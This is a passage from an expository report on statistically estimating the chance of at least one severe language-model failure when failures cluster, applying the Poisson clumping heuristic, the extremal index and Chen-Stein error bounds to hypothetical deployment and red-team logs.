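# Estimating the chance of at least one severe language model failure when failures come in clumps

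## The question and the quantities it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a query. Occasionally the text is seriously harmful, such as when it gives usable instructions for making a poison gas. Developers use records of their models' outputs to estimate how often such failures will happen and the chance of at least one. The standard calculation assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to produce a failure. Real failures often arrive together, because one person retries a request that nearly worked or many people paste in the same trick, and the standard calculation then overstates the chance of seeing any failure. The Poisson clumping heuristic, a method from probability theory, addresses this by counting groups of failures instead of single ones. *The Heuristic* (Aldous, 1989), the opening chapter of a book on the method, introduces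 its terms. No published study appears to have applied the method to records of language model failures, though studies of how models fail supply much of the evidence it needs.

Suppose a developer has a log of 200,000 queries, 12 of which ended in severe failures, a rate of 6 per 100,000. The model is about to receive another 10,000 queries, and the developer must estimate the chance that at least one of them ends in a severe failure. These figures are hypothetical but realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of three ChatGPT deployments and found unsafe assistance with self-harm in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies in the GPT-5 sample.

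### Severe failures, logs, streams and rates

A severe failure is an output that a fixed grading rule marks as harmful above a stated level of severity. The rule must be fixed because the number of failures counted depends on it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders from published research on the same outputs. Of 520 replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one grader flagged 1.9% and another flagged 7.7%, partly because the second wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The rate also depends on the cutoff. With one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

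The log is the ordered record of N queries with their outputs and grades. Where the developer keeps them, it also includes the user, the time, the source of the prompt and the model version. For example, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, includes the time of each exchange, the model, the user's country and a scrambled form of the IP address. The scrambled address stood in for a user name because users didn't need an account. The order of the entries matters because it helps show whether failures come in clumps. A uniform random sample of a very large stream, like the ones Williams and colleagues drew, is a good basis for estimating a rate, but it separates most queries from their neighbours, so four failures within ten minutes may leave one failure in the sample, or none.

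The query stream is the sequence of queries a model receives, including any repeats and bursts. It usually contains related requests. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had sent the same jailbreak prompt (a text written to get round a model's safety training) a total of 3,903 times. At least one of two toxicity classifiers flagged about 62% of the replies.

The failure rate, p, is the probability that a query taken at random from a given stream ends in a severe failure. It depends on both the model and the stream. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of one severe behaviour, excessive consumption of computing resources, for twelve models, and the estimates vary substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. Kaur (2026) argues more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,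 that a new scoring rule or a new way of eliciting harm changes the measured rate even though the model stays the same.

### The answer if queries are independent

From the log, the developer estimates p as 12/200,000 = 0.00006. A single query passes without a severe failure with probability 1 - p. If the queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, the probability that all n of them pass is the product of n such factors, (1 - p)^n. At least one failure is the opposite case, so

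P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 - p is very nearly -p. That makes (1 - p)^n very nearly exp(-np), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Hence

P(at least one) ≈ 1 - exp(-np).

For the next 10,000 queries np = 0.6, and both formulas give 45%. They part only in the fifth decimal place.

Large differences in risk between prompts do not by themselves invalidate the simple formula. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single sample of the model's output to that fixed prompt contains the failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product, over all n queries, of (1 - elicitation probability). If the queries are independent draws from the same stream, that product averages out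 to (1 - p)^n, where p is the mean elicitation probability. The formula can fail when the draws are not independent, for instance when one risky prompt makes it more likely that the next is risky too.

Errors in p, however, directly change the answer. If a laxer grader had flagged 48 outputs in the same log instead of 12, a fourfold difference like the one Wan and colleagues found, np would be 2.4 and the answer would be 91%.

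The term exp(-np) comes from the Poisson distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each possible count of events when there are many opportunities for an event, each opportunity has a small chance of producing one, and one event makes another neither more nor less likely. If the average count is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

exp(-λ) λ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. Setting k = 0 leaves exp(-λ), the probability of no event. With λ = 0.6 the probabilities are 54.9% for no failure, 32.9% for one, 9.9% for two and 2.3% for three or more. The mean and the variance of a Poisson count are both λ. A set of counts whose variance is well above its mean is therefore a sign that the events do not arrive independently at a steady rate.

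### Twelve failures in four bursts

The 45% estimate uses no information about the failures except their total number. Suppose the developer checks where the 12 failures occur in the log and finds four bursts, of 4, 3, 3 and 2 failures, each within a short run of related queries.

The log can be divided into 20 consecutive stretches of 10,000 queries, each as long as the period the developer wants to forecast. Twelve failures scattered independently would fall in about nine of the stretches, matching the earlier 45% estimate. Four tight bursts would fall in only about four. The average is 0.6 failures per stretch in both cases, but the bursts concentrate the failures in fewer stretches, so the chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000 queries is nearer 20% than 45%. The clumping formula calculates this chance more precisely by applying the Poisson distribution to the bursts.

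The counts look inconsistent with independent failures. A Poisson count with mean 0.6 is three or more about 2% of the time, so most sets of 20 stretches would have no count that high. If each burst falls in a different stretch, this log has three such counts, and the variance of the 20 counts is about 1.5, against a mean of 0.6.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers the same effect in language model tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. If the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation. The developer's 12 failures are therefore closer to four pieces of evidence than to 12, which makes the corrected estimate less certain as well as lower. Kaur adds that, at a given failure rate, any positive correlation within families of similar prompts raises the chance that a test finds no failures.

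### Rate, expected number, chance of at least one

Three targets are easy to confuse, and published work does confuse them. The first is the failure rate p, which describes a single query and is 6 per 100,000 in the example. The second is the expected number of failures, np, which is 0.6 over the next 10,000 queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this second target, multiplying a measured failure probability by an expected query volume. Bursts don't affect that calculation, because averages add up whether or not the events are linked, but they do change the third target, the chance of at least one failure.

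*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the expected number of harmful outputs to approximate the chance of at least one. Its example, in a footnote, is a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, so the expected number, np, is 1. The approximation is good only when np is much smaller than 1. If the queries are independent, the chance here is 63%. The other 37% of days have no harmful outputs, and days with two or more bring the average up to 1. The footnote only motivates the paper's work, but a developer who read np as a probability in this report's example would report 60% instead of 45%, before any correction for bursts.

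Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a more consequential mix-up between the rate and the chance. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. The 31% came from one output per harmful request, while the 89% came, in effect, from counting a request as a success if any of 392 outputs was harmful. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

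Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, with 49 outputs per prompt at each of 49 settings. They found that similar single-try success rates can come with very different chances of at least one success per prompt. The single-try rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. At low temperatures, successes came mainly from a smaller set of prompts that worked often. At higher temperatures, many of those prompts worked less often, but more of the others worked occasionally.

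Which target a developer needs depends on how the consequences are spread across failures. A developer staffing a team to review harmful outputs needs the expected number of them, since each one takes up a reviewer's time. The rate is enough to compare two versions of a model on the same stream. The chance of at least one failure is the right target when the first failure does most of the harm. Jones and colleagues choose it for high-stakes risks, where even a single failure can be catastrophic. For example, once a model has given someone working instructions for a dangerous chemical, a second copy to the same person adds little harm. A developer also needs this chance if it has promised to withdraw a model after any severe failure, or if it must decide whether a trial of 10,000 queries can go ahead without a person checking the outputs first. This target is too coarse when every further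 failure does new harm, because a burst of 40 counts the same as a single failure.

### Red-team logs and deployment logs

Testers, or programs standing in for them, choose the inputs in a red-team log because they expect those inputs to cause harm. A deployment log records whatever users send, and some of those users are also attackers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft, distinguishes adversarial users, who try to defeat the safeguards, from benign users who accidentally trigger harmful content, and says the accidental case is probably worse.

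The two kinds of log can give very different rates for the same model. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in production. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had caused misbehaviour before, the rate was 16.9%, more than a thousand times higher. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other. For requests about non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the picked prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 in production. Kaur explains that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to deployment traffic, zero failures in the test put no upper limit on the deployment rate, since all the failures may lie among inputs that the test hardly covers.

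Developers keep red-team logs because the worst failures are too rare to show up in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its traffic-based method can measure, and leaves rarer behaviour to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

Bursts also form differently in the two logs. Those in deployment come from retries and copied prompts, while those in a red-team log come from testers who keep working at a weak spot once they have found it. Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial when each is shaped by the reply to the last. The failure rate and the degree of grouping may differ between the two kinds of log. The developer's estimate, corrected or not, holds for the next 10,000 queries only if they arrive the way the logged ones did, and a red-team log needs a further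 adjustment before it can be used to forecast failures among users.

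## How the clumping approximation works

The Poisson clumping heuristic applies the Poisson distribution to the four bursts in the developer's log, then works back from the bursts to the 12 failures. Aldous calls the heuristic's language "more than slightly vague". The heuristic is a way to find a formula, but it does not prove the formula. Other work in probability theory establishes when the formula holds and how large its error can be.

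### From bursts to a formula

Aldous introduces the heuristic with a queue with one server. A queue that becomes unusually long tends to stay long for a while, so the moments when it is that long come in groups separated by ordinary periods. Severe failures in a log can also come in groups. Each group is a clump, and the number of failures in it is the clump size, C. A failure on its own is a clump of size 1.

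If clumps are rare and far apart, one clump barely affects when the next begins. Their starting points then behave like independent rare events, so the number of clumps in n queries roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Let r be the clump rate, the expected number of clumps per query. Then n queries contain nr clumps on average, and the chance of no clump is about exp(-nr).

The clump rate follows from the failure rate p and the mean clump size, E[C]. A log of N queries holds about Nr clumps with E[C] failures each, which makes Nr × E[C] failures. By the definition of the failure rate, it also holds about Np failures. So

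p = r × E[C], and therefore r = p/E[C].

A stretch of queries has no failures exactly when it has no clumps, which gives

P(at least one) ≈ 1 - exp(-np/E[C]).

In the developer's log, E[C] is 12/4 = 3 and r is 0.00006/3 = 0.00002. The expected number of clumps in the next 10,000 queries is 0.2, so the chance of at least one severe failure is 1 - exp(-0.2), or 18%. The formula for independent failures gave 45%. Counting the stretches of the log that contained a burst gave 20%. This is slightly higher than the clumping estimate because the count put every burst in a different stretch, while the Poisson distribution allows two in the same stretch.

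The formula ignores any burst already under way when the 10,000 queries begin. This hardly matters if bursts are short. If each burst lasted 100 queries, the chance of starting in the middle of one would be about 0.2%. If bursts lasted tens of thousands of queries, the omission would be serious, and it would also be hard to say where one clump ended and the next began.

### Fewer occasions, more failures on each

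At a fixed failure rate, larger clumps lower the chance of at least one failure but raise the average number of failures when any occur. The table shows this for a stretch of queries in which the expected number of failures, np, is 2.

| Mean clump size | Chance of at least one failure | Mean number of failures when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 6.1 |
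| 10 | 18% | 11.0 |

In every row, the second column multiplied by the third gives 2. With a mean clump size of 10, most stretches have no failures and the rest average about 11.

The size of the correction depends on np, the expected number of failures. When np is well below 1, clumping divides the chance of at least one failure by almost exactly the mean clump size. The correction makes little difference once np is large enough that several clumps are expected. For example, with np = 50 and a mean clump size of 10, the expected number of clumps is 5 and the chance of at least one failure is still 99%.

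Larger clumps lower the chance of at least one failure when the failure rate is fixed, but not when the failure rate rises in proportion to clump size. Suppose users start to retry more often after a harmful reply and get more harmful replies as a result. The log then has more failures in the same number of clumps. The failure rate and the mean clump size rise by the same factor, so the clump rate and the chance of at least one failure stay the same.

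A fuller version of the approximation also describes how many failures to expect. Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, give the example of large earthquakes, which often set off several more in quick succession. If the number of clumps is roughly Poisson and the clumps are roughly independent, with sizes from the same distribution, then the total number of events approximately follows a compound Poisson distribution. One can simulate the total by drawing the number of clumps from a Poisson distribution with mean ν, drawing a size for each clump, and adding up the sizes. The total is zero only when there are no clumps, so the chance of no event is exp(-ν), whatever the clump sizes.

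The mean of a compound Poisson total is ν × E[C], and its variance is ν × E[C²]. For the developer's next 10,000 queries, ν is 0.2. The bursts of 4, 3, 3 and 2 failures have a mean squared size of 38/4 = 9.5. The predicted variance is therefore 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9, compared with a mean of 0.6. The counts in the log's 20 stretches had a variance of about 1.5, which is reasonably close for a log with only four bursts.

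The compound Poisson version also gives the chance of a large burst. Chen and Röllin note that clumps of each size have their own independent Poisson count. Three of the developer's four bursts had three or more failures, so the expected number of such bursts in the next 10,000 queries is 0.15, and the chance of at least one is 14%. A developer who cares about how many harmful outputs occur, not just whether any do, can use this figure alongside the 18%.

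### The extremal index

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values, provides a rigorous version of the heuristic. Suppose a grader gives the i-th output a severity score X_i, and an output counts as a severe failure if its score exceeds a threshold u. Statisticians call a score above u an exceedance. A run of n queries has no severe failure exactly when the largest of its n scores is at or below u.

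Results in this field concern what happens as n grows. If the threshold stayed fixed, the number of exceedances would grow without limit, so the theory raises the threshold as n increases. It uses a threshold u_n for which the expected number of exceedances, n × P(X_1 > u_n), approaches a constant τ. For independent scores, the chance of no exceedance then approaches exp(-τ). Leadbetter (1982), in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, studied sequences with local dependence, for which the limit is

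P(max(X_1, ..., X_n) ≤ u_n) → exp(-θτ),

where θ is a number from 0 to 1. Leadbetter called θ the extremal index. When θ is 1, exceedances don't cluster. The closer it is to 0, the stronger the clustering.

A developer has one value of n and one threshold, and so uses the limit as an approximation, with np in place of τ:

P(at least one) ≈ 1 - exp(-θnp).

This matches the heuristic's formula if θ = 1/E[C], which is usually the case. The clump rate r is then θp. In the developer's log, θ is 1/3.

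Many graders return only "harmful" or "not harmful", so there are no scores to compare with a threshold. Parts of the theory still apply in principle. Segers (2006) showed in *Rare events, temporal dependence, and the extremal index* that they hold for rare events in general, not only for high scores.

*Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index* (Abadi, Freitas and Freitas, 2018) describes a sequence whose extremal index θ can be calculated by hand. The scores Y_i are independent, and X_i is the larger of Y_i and Y_(i-2). Every very high Y appears twice among the X values, two places apart, as if someone had sent the same prompt twice with another query in between. If a single Y exceeds the threshold with small probability q, each X exceeds it with probability p of about 2q, because it depends on two Y values. For n consecutive X values to stay below the threshold, all n + 2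 of the Y values they depend on must stay below it, which has probability (1 - q)^(n+2), or about exp(-nq) = exp(-np/2). The extremal index is therefore 1/2, and the clump size is 2.

### The two conditions

Leadbetter's result requires a stationary sequence, meaning one whose probabilities don't depend on the starting point. In symbols, (X_1, ..., X_k) has the same joint distribution as (X_(1+h), ..., X_(k+h)) for every length k and every shift h. A stationary sequence can contain bursts, as long as a burst is equally likely to begin anywhere in the log. Stationarity rules out a model update that changes the failure rate partway through and, strictly, a daily rhythm in the traffic, such as more attacks at night.

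The second condition is that distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent. Leadbetter's version, known as D(u_n), concerns only the absence of exceedances. Let A be the event that a chosen set of positions among the first n has no exceedance. Let B be the same event for another set, which starts at least ℓ positions after the first set ends. The condition is that

|P(A and B) - P(A) P(B)| ≤ α(n, ℓ)

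for every such pair of sets, where α(n, ℓ_n) approaches 0 for some choice of gap ℓ_n that becomes a negligible fraction of n. In a log, this means that a failure-free stretch gives almost no information about a stretch far enough away, and that "far enough" is short compared with the whole period. A faulty update that affects all queries at once would break this condition.

Earlier results also required a condition called D'(u_n), which prevents exceedances from occurring close together. Leadbetter found that in virtually all practical cases, D(u_n) alone is enough for the maximum to have the same type of limiting distribution as in an independent sequence. Dropping D'(u_n) may change only the constants, so local bursts of failures change the number in the exponent but not the exponential form of the formula.

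A short argument shows what each condition contributes. Divide the next n queries into k equal blocks, each much longer than a burst but much shorter than the whole period. Stationarity gives every block the same expected number of failures, np/k. That expected number also equals the chance that a block has any failures, multiplied by the mean number of failures in the blocks that have some. Call this mean m. The chance that a given block has a failure is then np/(km). Because distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent, the chance that all k blocks are free of failures is about

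(1 - np/(km))^k ≈ exp(-np/m).

So θ is about 1/m. If each of the developer's four bursts falls in a different block of 10,000 queries, m is 12/4 = 3, which equals the mean clump size. Much longer blocks would often hold several bursts, making m too large.

### How large the error can be

A limit theorem doesn't tell the developer how good the approximation is for 10,000 queries. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, give a bound on the error, using a method that Louis Chen adapted from work by Charles Stein. The bound applies to any collection of events that may depend on one another. For each position i, let X_i now be 1 if the event happens there and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_i be the probability that it happens. Let W be the total number of events and λ its mean. For each position, choose a neighbourhood B_i, which is a set of positions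 that includes i itself and, ideally, every position whose outcome is closely linked to the outcome at i. Then

|P(W = 0) - exp(-λ)| ≤ min(1, 1/λ) × (b1 + b2 + b3),

where

b1 = the sum of p_i p_j over all i and all j in B_i,

b2 = the sum of P(X_i = 1 and X_j = 1) over all i and all j in B_i other than i,

b3 = the sum over all i of E|E(X_i | the outcomes outside B_i) - p_i|.

The first term, b1, measures how often events would fall in the same neighbourhood by chance if they were independent. It is small when events are rare and neighbourhoods are small compared with the whole. The second term, b2, measures how often events occur together within a neighbourhood, and it is large when they come in clumps. The third term, b3, measures dependence beyond the neighbourhood. It is the average amount by which knowing all the outcomes outside the neighbourhood of i would shift the chance of an event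 at i, summed over all positions i.

Coin tosses show why the events counted should be clumps. Suppose we want the chance that a run of at least ten heads begins somewhere in the first 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and we count every position that begins ten heads in a row. The expected count is 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, so the Poisson formula would give a 62% chance of at least one. But a run of 12 heads contains three such positions, so the positions come in clumps, and b2 is close to 2. A bound that large is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

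Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1990), in *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method*, use the longest run of heads as one of their main examples. The remedy is to count a position only if it is the first toss or comes just after a tail, so that each long run counts once. Chen and Röllin call this declumping. The expected count falls to about 0.49, and the estimated chance of at least one run becomes 39%. Two counted runs can't begin within ten tosses of each other, so b2 is zero, and outcomes more than ten tosses apart are independent, so b3 is zero too. The remaining term, b1, limits the error in the 39% to about 0.6 percentage points. Mathematicians still use declumping. *Rare subtree patterns in size-conditioned Bienaymé trees* (2026) introduces declumped counts for patterns in random trees, where one long chain of single branches contains many overlapping shorter chains.

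We can do the same calculation for the developer's log, assuming that each burst fits within 50 queries and extending each query's neighbourhood 50 queries to either side. If the events are single failures, b1 for the next 10,000 queries is 10,000 × 101 × 0.00006², or about 0.004. We can estimate b2 by counting the ordered pairs of failures within each burst. Bursts of 4, 3, 3 and 2 contain 12 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 26 such pairs in 200,000 queries, or 1.3 per 10,000, which again makes the bound useless.

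Now suppose the developer counts a failure only if the previous 50 queries had no failures. Each burst counts once, at its first failure, and λ is 0.2. Two counted failures can't lie within 50 queries of each other, so b2 is zero, and b1 is only about 0.0004.

The remaining term, b3, depends on how the stream works and is hard to estimate from a log with four bursts. Suppose that knowing everything outside the neighbourhood would typically shift the chance of a new clump at a given query by a tenth of its value. Then b3 is 10,000 × 0.000002 = 0.02, and the 18% is within about two percentage points of the correct answer. If the typical shift were as large as the chance itself, b3 would be 0.2, and the bound would allow any answer from 0% to 38%. A developer who relies on the bound therefore needs some reason to believe that separate bursts are nearly independent. The bound also assumes that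 the clump rate is known, so it leaves out the uncertainty from estimating that rate from only four clumps.

The bound can cover the sizes of the clumps as well as their number. Arratia and colleagues show in the 1990 paper that labeling each event, for example with the size of its clump, leaves b1 and b2 unchanged. When b3 is also small, their results justify the compound Poisson approximation for the total number of failures.

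### When θ differs from one over the mean clump size

The equality θ = 1/E[C] can fail. Smith (1988), in *A Counterexample Concerning the Extremal Index*, constructed a sequence whose extremal index is 1/2 even though its exceedances occur singly in the limit. For that sequence, 1/E[C] is 1, twice the true value of θ.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a log holds 1,000 severe failures, of which 500 occur on their own and 500 form a single burst, perhaps because a script kept resending one prompt. The log has 501 clumps with a mean size of almost exactly 2. Now consider longer and longer logs in which the giant bursts become larger and rarer but still account for half of the failures on average. The share of clumps that are giant bursts shrinks towards zero, so the limiting distribution of clump sizes contains only the value 1. Because giant bursts hardly ever occur,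 the chance of no failure depends on the failures that occur on their own, which are half of the expected total. It therefore approaches exp(-τ/2), and θ is 1/2.

Abadi and colleagues explain Smith's example as a mixture of behaviour with θ = 0 and θ = 1. They also construct new examples from systems that evolve by a fixed rule, with an exceedance whenever the state comes close to one of two special points. The state moves away from one of these points so slowly that exceedances near it come in extremely long runs. Near the other point, they come singly or in ordinary clumps. In all these cases, θ still equals one over the limit of the mean clump sizes for finite sequences. Using the mean of the limiting distribution of sizes instead gives the wrong answer, because the giant clumps have dropped out of that distribution.

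A developer with finite logs can make a similar mistake by taking the failure rate and the mean clump size from different data. Suppose the failure rate comes from a year of monitoring that includes a few giant bursts, and the mean clump size comes from one quiet week in which every failure occurred alone. If giant bursts supply half of the year's failures, as in the example, the calculated clump rate is twice the true rate. With np = 2, the estimated chance of at least one failure is then 86% instead of the correct 63%.

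Using a single log for both quantities avoids this problem. The failure rate is then the number of failures divided by N, and the mean clump size is the number of failures divided by the number of clumps. Dividing the failure rate by the mean clump size cancels the number of failures, so the estimated clump rate is the number of clumps divided by N. A giant burst adds one to the number of clumps whether it contains 50 failures or 50,000.

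### The clump around a randomly chosen failure

The mean clump size must be an average over clumps. An average over failures gives a larger number, because it counts each clump once for every failure in it. Suppose a log has two clumps, of sizes 1 and 9. Their mean size is 5. But nine of the ten failures belong to the large clump, so the average over failures is (1 × 1 + 9 × 9)/10 = 8.2.

*Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* (Janßen and Segers, 2022) distinguishes the typical clump from the inspected clump, which is the clump around a random failure. The inspected clump tends to be larger because large clumps contain more of the failures. This closely resembles the inspection paradox, in which a passenger who arrives at a bus stop at a random time tends to land in one of the longer gaps between buses. The paper shows that the mean size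 of an inspected clump is E[C²]/E[C], where C is the size of a typical clump. The two means are equal only if all clumps have the same size, and only the typical mean gives the extremal index.

For the developer's bursts of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the inspected mean is 38/12, or about 3.2, close to the typical mean of 3. The gap is larger when burst sizes vary more. Suppose instead that each severe failure had a fixed 2/3 chance of being followed by another in the same burst. The typical mean would still be 3, but most bursts would be short and a few long, and the inspected mean would be 5. Using 5 in the formula would lower the developer's estimate from 18% to 11%, and this mistake always makes the model look safer than it is.

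Reviewers can easily make this mistake if they sample failures from a log, read the queries around each one and average the sizes of the bursts they find. They can avoid it by counting each clump once, from its first failure, which is how Janßen and Segers define the typical clump. Their work also shows that θ can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen failure is the last in its clump. With clumps of 1 and 9, two of the ten failures are last, so θ is 0.2, or one over the mean clump size of 5. In the developer's log, four of the 12 failures are last, so θ is 1/3. Reviewers who have only a random sample of failures can therefore still estimate θ by recording whether another failure follows each one in the same clump.

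## Which kinds of correlation the method can correct

The extremal index θ corrects for bursts of related queries, as when one person rewords a refused request 20 times. The word "correlated" can also describe two other patterns of failure, which θ does not correct for. The failing inputs may resemble one another, as when a model mishandles almost any question about one chemical, even though the people who ask have no connection. This similarity needs no correction if the queries are independent. Or a shared cause, such as a faulty update, may change the failure rate of all queries at once, which needs a different calculation.

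Published estimates don't always separate these patterns. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* calls its expected number of failures a first-order approximation that assumes independent inferences and does not model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour. Bursts would not affect the expected number, but a faulty update could make it badly wrong by changing the failure rate.

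### Similar failing inputs from independent users

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the inputs that users send fall in a failure region, a set of similar inputs on which a model fails much more often than elsewhere. If the model always fails inside the region and never outside it, the failure rate p is 1/10,000. If 10,000 people then send one query each, and no one's choice of query affects anyone else's, the formula for independent queries is still exactly right, even though all the failures will look alike.

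To see why, let s_i be the elicitation probability of the i-th query, its chance of producing the failure. Here s_i is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, but the argument works for any values. Once the queries are known, the chance that they all pass is the product of the terms 1 - s_i. The developer doesn't know the queries in advance, so the chance of no failure is the average of this product over all the queries that might arrive. For independent quantities, the average of a product equals the product of the averages. Each s_i has mean p, so

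P(no failure) = E[(1 - s_1) × ... × (1 - s_n)] = E[1 - s_1] × ... × E[1 - s_n] = (1 - p)^n.

The elicitation probabilities affect the answer only through their mean. A model that always fails on 1 input in 10,000 and a model that fails on each input with probability 1/10,000 both have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 queries. Since (1 - p)^n is very nearly exp(-np) when p is small, θ is 1.

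The proof applies only to future queries, and it requires a fixed model and a fixed distribution of inputs. If a developer reruns the same 10,000 prompts every week, the chance of a failure is 100% if the list contains a prompt from the region and zero otherwise. The 63% is the approximate share of randomly chosen lists that would contain such a prompt. For a known list, the developer should use the product of the individual terms.

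Treating separate failures as a burst because they look alike can produce a large error. Suppose all 12 failures in the developer's log concerned the same chemical but came from 12 unconnected users at unrelated times. Counting them as one clump would set θ to 1/12 and cut the estimate for the next 10,000 queries from the correct 45% to 5%.

### One user with 20 variants

Now keep the same failure region but change how the queries arrive. Instead of 10,000 people with one query each, 500 people each choose a subject at random and send 20 variants of one request. If the subject lies in the region, all 20 variants fail. Any single query still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the expected number of failures is still 1. But there are now only 500 independent chances to enter the region, so the chance of at least one failure is

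1 - (1 - 1/10,000)^500 = 4.9%.

Every clump has 20 failures, so θ is 1/20, and the clumping formula gives the same 4.9%. Real users sometimes repeat prompts on this scale. The 211 WildChat users who sent the same jailbreak prompt sent it an average of about 18 times each.

But variants of a request don't always fail together. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. To see how this affects θ, suppose each variant inside the region fails independently with probability s. A user in the region then gets 20s failures on average, and at least one with probability 1 - (1 - s)^20. The mean clump size is the first quantity divided by the second, and θ is its reciprocal. The table shows the results for 500 users with 20 variants each.

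| Chance that a variant in the region fails | Mean clump size | θ | Chance of at least one failure, assuming independence | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.05 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.10 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.44 | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

When variants rarely fail, 20 attempts seldom produce more than one failure, and the correction hardly matters. In the table, a repair that cuts the failure probability inside the region from 100% to 10% reduces the expected number of failures tenfold, but it lowers the chance of at least one only from 4.9% to 4.3%, because a user who makes 20 attempts there will usually still cause a failure.

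### Evidence that failures concentrate on similar inputs

Language models sometimes fail mainly on a narrow set of inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* using school maths problems. They wrote nine templates in which names and numbers could vary, generated about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small models. The failures were wrong answers, not harmful outputs, so the study is only indirect evidence about severe failures.

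One template gives the ratio of sugar to water in a drink and asks for the amount of sugar. In 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures on this problem, the water term of the ratio was 1, which was one of 15 equally common values. The failure rate at that value was therefore more than 80 times the rate at the others. The model repeatedly made an unnecessary conversion between cups and teaspoons. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, involved the fraction 2/7. On a problem about harvesting fruit, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved a field size of 35.

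These are the most striking cases the paper highlights, and failures in others were much less concentrated. Gemini got a problem about popcorn wrong 2.6% of the time, for example, and those failures were spread fairly evenly over the possible values. The way the test counted failures also made them more concentrated. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several outputs to each problem and counted a failure only when the vote was wrong or tied. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, and the failures became more concentrated as the number of votes rose. A chatbot that gives one output per query would probably have more scattered failures.

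Jones and colleagues provide evidence closer to severe failures. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries independently, then estimated how likely each query was to elicit harmful information. Much of the risk often came from the few queries most likely to elicit it. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) collects further evidence that errors repeat, including a study in which two error types made up 86% of failures on a programming test. But one of those types, AssertionError, is what Python reports when a program fails a check, so failures with this label may come from different mistakes.

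Failures are easier to find when they are concentrated among certain values. Kim and colleagues began by choosing problems uniformly, then over ten rounds shifted the choice towards values that had caused failures. To keep the estimate valid for the original mix of problems, they weighted each failure by the problem's original probability of selection divided by its new one. For Gemini on the fruit problem, this method needed about 1/156 as many queries as uniform sampling to reach the same precision. On the popcorn problem, it needed almost as many queries as uniform sampling.

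Concentration does not make an ordinary random sample less precise, though. With n independent queries, the number of failures has variance np(1 - p), whether the failures come from one narrow region or from everywhere. A tester who knows where the region is can reduce the variance by choosing a better sample.

Concentration does not lower θ either. When each maths problem is a fresh random choice, a water term of 1 in one problem doesn't make it more likely in the next, so θ is 1 even if 86% of the failures share that value. If a tester instead worked through the problems in order of the water term, the same failures would arrive in one long stretch. A guided search can have a similar effect, because it moves towards failures as it finds them. Failures that pile up in its later rounds result from the search and are little help in predicting how failures will arrive from users.

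### Failures grouped within tasks

Failures within a single task can also be strongly clustered. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 600 simulated computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports. The agent must find out what is true and act on it. Each task has 2 to 14 required checks (3,284 across all tasks), and the agent must pass all of them to pass the task.

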